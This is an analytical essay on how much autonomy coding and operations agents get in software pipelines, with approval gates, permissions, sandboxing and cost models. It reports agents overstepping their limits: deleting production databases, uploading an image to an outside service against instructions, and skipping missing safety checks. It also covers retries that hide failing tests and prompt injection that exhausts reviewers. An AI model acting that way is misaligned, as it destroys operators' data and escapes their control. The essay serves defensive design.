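Deletion is the largest group, and Halamish and Tokarev attribute most of it to coding agents that worked without a confirmation gate. The PocketOS incident fits that pattern, as does the Cost Explorer incident if the newspaper's account is correct.

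The count of 188 cases is much less precise than it looks. The categories add up to 218, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one. Three cases listed separately each involve a $47,000 bill, so the collection may include one story several times. It also includes the disputed Kiro incident and repeats the claim that PocketOS permanently lost data. Some cases involve robotaxis and trading agents, which have little to do with software delivery.

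Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series promoting Agent Guardian, the company's product for protecting against this kind of damage, so Cyera benefits if customers think the problem is large and growing. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to wider use of coding agents, but more people may also have started to report such incidents.

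The collection cannot provide a failure rate because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed without harm. If agents with write access had carried out a million tasks, 65 deletions would be one in about 15,000. With a billion tasks, they would be one in about 15 million. Many failures also never become public. Dramatic deletions attract attention, while a company can quietly correct a wrong permission or a leaked key. The collection is therefore useful as a list of what can go wrong, but the proportions of each kind of failure may be quite different in practice.

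### Three common causes

#### Inherited human permissions

Kiro reportedly had its operator's role, and the PocketOS agent used a token that Crane had created for himself. Halamish and Tokarev recommend that an agent never have more access than the user it works for. That limit is too weak, because Kiro would have met it. An agent needs its own account, with only the permissions its task requires. A separate account also makes it possible to tell the agent's actions from the engineer's in the audit log.

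#### Production within reach of a routine task

The PocketOS task concerned staging, so a reviewer who looked only at the task would have considered it low-risk. The danger came from a file the task didn't need. Suppose a developer at the shop asks an agent to repair the test copy of the checkout service on a laptop that still holds a production token from last month's emergency. The agent's effective authority includes production, even if nobody mentions production. Running the agent on a separate machine with no production credentials would remove that risk.

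#### Backups within the same blast radius

A backup is little use against an agent's mistake if the credential that deletes the data can also delete the backup. PocketOS had a copy that the deletion did not reach, but it was three months old, and without Railway's offsite copies the company would have had to reconstruct everything since then. If the shop copied its orders every midnight to an account that its delivery pipeline could not access, it would lose at most two hours and ten minutes of orders in a deletion at 02:10.

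A delay before deletion, like Railway's, can save even those orders, but only if someone notices within 48 hours. That is likely when a whole database disappears. If an agent instead changes a few hundred orders incorrectly, the service keeps running and each new backup copies the errors. The shop would also need to keep older backups and check its orders against an independent record, such as the payment provider's.

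## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

Even if a team gives its agent an account with limited permissions and no access to the backups, the team still has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking. Engineers and researchers have proposed at least four ways to make that decision.

### Keep production authority with people

The simplest approach is to let agents read widely and leave every production change to a person. Khachatryan, in *AI Agents in CI/CD*, recommends basing an agent's read access on how much the team trusts the change under review. An agent reviewing a stranger's pull request would see only the repository, while an agent on a trusted branch could also see some data from running systems. Production changes would go through a separate, approved path.

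Anthropic's lesson on pipelines includes a way to enforce limits on what an agent may do alone. Each environment has its own deployment server, and a job that deploys to staging has only the staging token. In production, the agent's list of permitted tools omits the release tool. A script lets a release through only if the release manager has approved it, and the release is blocked if the script fails to run.

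The best argument for this approach is that it works even if the team doesn't know how often its agent is wrong. It also loses little time in the checkout outage, where the analyst saved 24 minutes and permission to roll back would have saved only ten more. Vendors still build agents this way. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a page of product announcements, the debugging agent introduced for Azure Container Apps in November 2026 only proposes fixes and never changes a customer's resources.

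But the rule is hard to keep. One reader told Khachatryan that their team's agent stayed read-only for about two weeks before someone said to just let it fix the problem. A team that keeps the rule may face more requests than it can examine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that people cannot approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions. Even in Anthropic's lesson, the agent may roll back production alone.

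### Widen authority as a record builds up

A team could instead give an agent more authority as it proves reliable. The Singapore Consensus recommends using data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. People could then stop approving actions the agent reliably gets right and have more time to review the rest.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of a team whose agent installs small library updates alone, because the team considers its tests and vulnerability scanner a sufficient check. Any change to the login code needs a human-approved plan. The team writes down these levels of autonomy and revises them after seeing a few months of results.

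Some designs make authority easier to lose than to gain. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) requires evidence of competence and a recorded human decision before an agent gains more authority, but demotes the agent automatically when its work gets worse. *Soei* also demotes agents automatically, for example after a model upgrade makes them less reliable.

It is hard to decide how much evidence is enough to let an agent act alone. Microsoft suggests that Azure customers observe an agent for two to four weeks. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* sets numerical thresholds for moving up its four tiers. The agent in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, is already in use but still needs approval for every job it submits. Before its developers let it resubmit repaired jobs alone, they want evidence that it can do so without human correction.

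### What the promotion thresholds establish

The thresholds in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* rest on small samples, so they are less demanding than they look. The last column below gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of an agent that only just passes.

| Promotion | Threshold | A bare pass | True rate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| From recommending to acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | 26 of 30 | 70 to 95% |
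| From acting with approval to acting alone within limits | 90% approval over 50 actions | 45 of 50 | 79 to 96% |
| From limited to full autonomy under audit | 95% success over 100 deployments | 95 of 100 | 89 to 98% |

An agent that gets approval for 45 of 50 actions might have a true approval rate as low as 80 percent or as high as 96 percent. A team would need to see 49 approvals in 50 to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least 90 percent.

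The last promotion also requires zero policy violations in those 100 deployments. An agent that breaks a rule in 3 percent of deployments would pass that test about one time in 21. Ruling out a violation rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean deployments, or roughly two and a half years at the 3.2 deployments a day in the paper's table.

The paper's trial gave the agent more authority on a fixed schedule, with two weeks of recommendations, two weeks of approvals and four weeks of limited autonomy. People overrode the agent in 12.6 percent of cases according to the table and 14.3 percent according to the text. If approval means letting the agent's decision stand, the approval rate was 87.4 or 85.7 percent, below the 90 percent threshold in either case, but the paper doesn't give a separate rate for the two weeks of approvals.

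A waiting period is even weaker when the action is rare. If the shop's agent proposes four rollbacks in four weeks and the engineer approves them all, the true approval rate could be as low as 47 percent. A shop that needs one rollback a month would take more than four years to collect 50 proposals.

By then the shop would have replaced the model several times. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a record describes one combination of model, prompt and surrounding software, so changing any of them reopens the question of whether the agent can act alone. A record also covers only one kind of action, so hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace credentials. Jarmak concludes that where failures are rare but severe, a team's own records may never justify giving an agent autonomy, even if every result so far has been good.

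#### Agreement is not correctness

A high approval rate is evidence that reviewers agreed with the agent, not that the agent was right. After 50 or more prompts, testers in Anthropic's experiment approved planted dangerous commands often enough to meet a 90 percent approval threshold.

A high approval rate can also hide corrections. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after fixing its time range or target. The approval rate is 100 percent, yet the agent would repeat the error every time it acted alone. A team should therefore record what reviewers changed and what happened afterwards, including any reversal. Weber and Taneja also recommend planting errors to find out whether reviewers approve actions because the agent is competent or because they have stopped checking.

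#### Better evidence

*agent-risk* (2026) uses a sounder kind of threshold. It set limits in advance and accepted a design only with 95 percent confidence that the design caused harm in at most 25 percent of runs and succeeded in at least 37 percent. This rule compares the limits with the pessimistic end of the estimate instead of the average. The limits suit a benchmark and are far too loose for a payment service, but a team could use the same method with stricter numbers.

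The researchers tested two designs that let an agent try again after a refusal, but the existing logs were not enough to judge either one. They reran the agent from saved points in earlier runs, then accepted one design and rejected the other. Live tests led to the same decisions. The shop could similarly replay old incidents in a test environment and see when its agent would have rolled back. This would produce 50 cases much faster than waiting for real outages, though the agent would face only faults the shop already knows about.

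### Restrict the environment

Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, assumes that an agent will eventually do the wrong thing. Mehta, who manages engineers working on the Azure SRE Agent at Microsoft, argues that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system, one click at a time. A team can safely allow more actions if software outside the agent's reach makes the harmful versions of those actions impossible.

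Some of the evidence for this argument comes from failures that involved no attacker. In one test, the agent's GitHub token expired, so it worked out from its own source code how to request a new one and got a researcher to complete the login. In another, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The network did not block the upload, although the instructions prohibited it.

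Microsoft now runs the agent's tools and the code it writes in a small virtual machine that can contact only approved destinations. The machine never holds a real credential. A tool that needs one gets a placeholder, which a proxy outside the machine replaces with a short-lived credential that works for one operation at one destination. The permissions of the person making the request also limit what the agent can reach, so a junior user can't use the agent to get an administrator's access.

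These measures protect against both mistakes and attacks, and they don't depend on a tired reviewer. But they can't establish that a permitted action is right. In another of Mehta's examples, an agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its computing resources. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent relied on a similar past case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. It used a valid credential for an operation it was allowed to perform.

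Microsoft plans to use a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence is current. Mehta calls this the least settled part of the design. In August 2026, the rule in production was still that the agent could read without approval, needed approval for every change, and could not delete anything. That rule is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's claim of 35,000 incidents handled autonomously, unless many of them needed no change to production.

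For the shutdown, a simple fixed rule would have been enough: if any of the five checks is missing, stop and call a person.

### Keep agents away from the pipeline's rules

Barnes and colleagues distinguish data-plane from control-plane authority, which suggests a different limit, under which agents may act on individual changes but never on approval gates, workflow files or deployment policies. They don't propose a permanent ban, but they attribute the safety of current systems to this limit and call control-plane safety the most urgent open problem.

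The case for the limit is strong because every other safeguard depends on it, including the checks on the agent itself. Barnes and colleagues also worry that an agent's authority may expand gradually. A team might let its agent write patches, then edit workflow files, then adjust deployment thresholds. Each step looks reasonable, but together they move control over releases from people to the agent.

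A limit on changing the rules is not sufficient, because some of the worst actions don't change any rules. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, changed no policy. Rule changes are also hard to distinguish from other changes, because edits to tests and workflow files arrive as ordinary pull requests, so a team has to list the files that count as rules.

### When an approval gate is worth its cost

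None of these proposals gives the shop a way to decide whether a particular gate is worth the delay. A rough calculation can help. Suppose an action is wrong with probability p, and a wrong action causes damage D. An approver stops a share r of the wrong actions, so the gate prevents p × r × D of damage on average. It also has a cost. If the service is down, each of the w minutes spent waiting costs c, and the approver's time costs h. The gate is worth keeping when

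p × r × D > c × w + h

Suppose the shop's agent is wrong 4 percent of the time and the engineer catches half of its errors. The outage costs $200 a minute, approval takes ten minutes, and the engineer's interrupted night costs $100. Each approval then costs $2,100 and has a 2 percent chance of stopping a wrong action, so requiring it is worthwhile only if a wrong action would cause more than $105,000 of damage. These figures are illustrative, but most needless rollbacks would cost far less than that, while one that made a night's orders unreadable might cost more.

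A shorter wait lowers the threshold considerably, to $25,000 with a rehearsed procedure and a two-minute decision. An automated check that takes a second and costs a few cents is worthwhile for almost any action, even if it catches only some errors.

A poor approver raises the threshold. If the engineer caught only 13.6 percent of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the threshold would be about $386,000. A threshold raised this way means that the gate is bad, and the team should improve it or withdraw the permission. The action is no safer for the agent to take alone, because p and D are unchanged.

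An approval gate can't catch a bad action that bypasses it. Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions that only a person should make, then found that some scripts skipped it when a component was missing. Mehta's team found that an agent could still perform a blocked action through another channel. A team should check its gate by rejecting a harmless proposal in a test environment and confirming that nothing happens.

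#### What the rule leaves out

The catch rate also depends on how many other gates a team has. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. When the system sent all 125 proposed actions to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64 percent of actions, that share fell to 42 percent. Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the percentages mean little, but the effect is plausible. A gate on a trivial action can make the gate on a dangerous one less effective, and h should include that effect.

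Agents can also repeat an error many times before anyone notices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that misreads one supplier's page and places forty bad orders before the monthly review. The book's cost model includes a term for errors that spread in this way. In one example, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions because errors can spread, even though the harm from an unreviewed action is a little under a third of the cost of a review. According to the book, nobody has measured the model's inputs in a real deployment. For the shop, D should cover every repetition that could happen before someone stops the agent.

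The people who estimate these numbers may also disagree. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It labeled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. A team should agree on its estimates before an outage, and test whether doubling or halving them changes the decision.

Finally, averages are a poor guide when a single loss could destroy the company. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models the best times for a person to check an agent's work, but the only loss it counts is time. It suggests that future work consider mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Jarmak also recommends always requiring human authorization for irreversible actions with a large blast radius.

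### When an attacker sets the error rate

The 4 percent error rate applies to mistakes the agent makes without an attacker's interference. If an attacker can plant text in material the agent reads, p could rise to 1 in the runs the attacker chooses.

If a wrong action would cause $5,000 of damage, then at the normal error rate a gate prevents an average of $100 in damage and costs $2,100, so the agent should act alone. If the action is certain to be wrong (p = 1), the gate prevents an average of $2,500 and is worth keeping. The damage needed to justify a gate falls from $105,000 at the normal error rate to $4,200 when p is 1. A long clean record doesn't justify removing the gate in that case, because it only shows how the agent behaved when nobody was attacking it.

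The attacker may also be able to reduce the catch rate by tiring the reviewer. Turan simulated an attack that hides one malicious request among routine ones. When the guard sent 88 percent of routine actions for approval, the malicious request got through 40 percent of the time after 50 routine actions. With a guard that sent only 26 percent, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 routine actions.

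If r fell to 0.4 in the $5,000 example, the gate would prevent only $2,000 of damage and would no longer pay for itself, even though the action was certain to be harmful. The shop would do better to keep outsiders' text from reaching the agent or remove the agent's power to act, as the Rule of Two recommends.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers another defense, checking the source of each instruction. Its policy never lets an agent take a consequential action alone on instructions from a retrieved document. The book tests the policy on 84 combinations of action, value and source. The agent may act alone in seven, needs review in 42, and may not act at all in 35.

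If the software labels the source correctly, this would stop a planted instruction to roll back, but not planted evidence, such as log text that makes a healthy release look faulty.

### Eight actions

The shop can now apply the proposals in order:

1. If an action changes the pipeline's rules or destroys something that nobody can restore, the agent may not take it alone, whatever its record.
2. If outsiders' text can reach the agent, the shop sets p to 1 and tries to remove that route before it adds a gate.
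3. For the remaining actions, the shop compares the damage a gate would prevent with what the gate would cost.
4. Where the agent may act alone, it starts within tight limits, and the shop restores the gate whenever the model, prompt or tools change.

The table uses the same 4 percent error rate and 50 percent catch rate as before. The dollar figures are again illustrative.

| Action | Damage if wrong | Gate prevents, on average | Gate prevents if p = 1 | Gate costs | The agent may |
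|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a pull request | $50 | $1 | $25 | $5 | Act alone if it cannot read private data |
| Rerun a failed test | $20 | $0.40 | $10 | $5 | Act alone, at most twice |
| Open a pull request | $100 | $2 | $50 | $5 | Act alone |
| Merge a small change outside payments | $1,000 | $20 | $500 | $30 | Act alone on employees' changes that pass automated checks |
| Release a version to all customers | $12,000 | $240 | $6,000 | $100 | Act after approval |
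| Roll back a release, with the rollback rehearsed and the data format unchanged | $5,000 | $100 | $2,500 | $2,100 | Act alone if it uses only measurements and the pipeline's own records |
| Delete stored orders | $2,000,000 | $40,000 | $1,000,000 | $100 | Never act |
| Change the approval rules | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 | $100 | Only propose |

If p is 1, every action in the table needs a gate, even a comment. An attacker gains little from making the shop rerun a test, so the shop can ignore that case. But a comment that publishes private data could cost far more than $50. Having a person approve every comment would wear out the reviewers, so it is better to keep private data away from the commenting agent.

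Rerunning a test takes little effort, but an agent that keeps retrying until the test passes can hide a real fault. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* caps retries at two for this reason. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies opening a pull request as reversible and merging code as only semi-reversible, so a team should let an agent merge only changes that a developer could easily revert.

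The release needs approval and the rollback does not, although a bad release would do only about twice as much damage as a bad rollback, because waiting costs much more during an outage. Ten minutes of outage cost $2,000, while holding a new version until the release manager considers it in the afternoon costs almost nothing because nothing is broken. Anthropic's lesson divides authority the same way.

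If the release had changed the order format, as the one in the checkout outage did, a wrong rollback might cost $150,000. The gate would then prevent $3,000 in losses on average, so the agent should ask for approval.

The agent should not be able to delete orders, even with approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorizes it. An approval gate with a 50 percent catch rate would still leave an average loss of $40,000 per request. An employee who needs to delete orders can take a backup and then use a separate credential.

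An agent may draft a change to the approval rules, but a named owner who did not request the change should decide whether to adopt it. The owner also needs a way to notice the gradual expansion that worries Barnes and colleagues. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats a change as a promotion if it allows even one consequential request that the old limits would have stopped. A higher spending limit or one fewer required approval would count, and the agent would need current evidence to justify it. The shop could run a list of sample requests through the old and new rules and show the owner every request that only the new rules allow.
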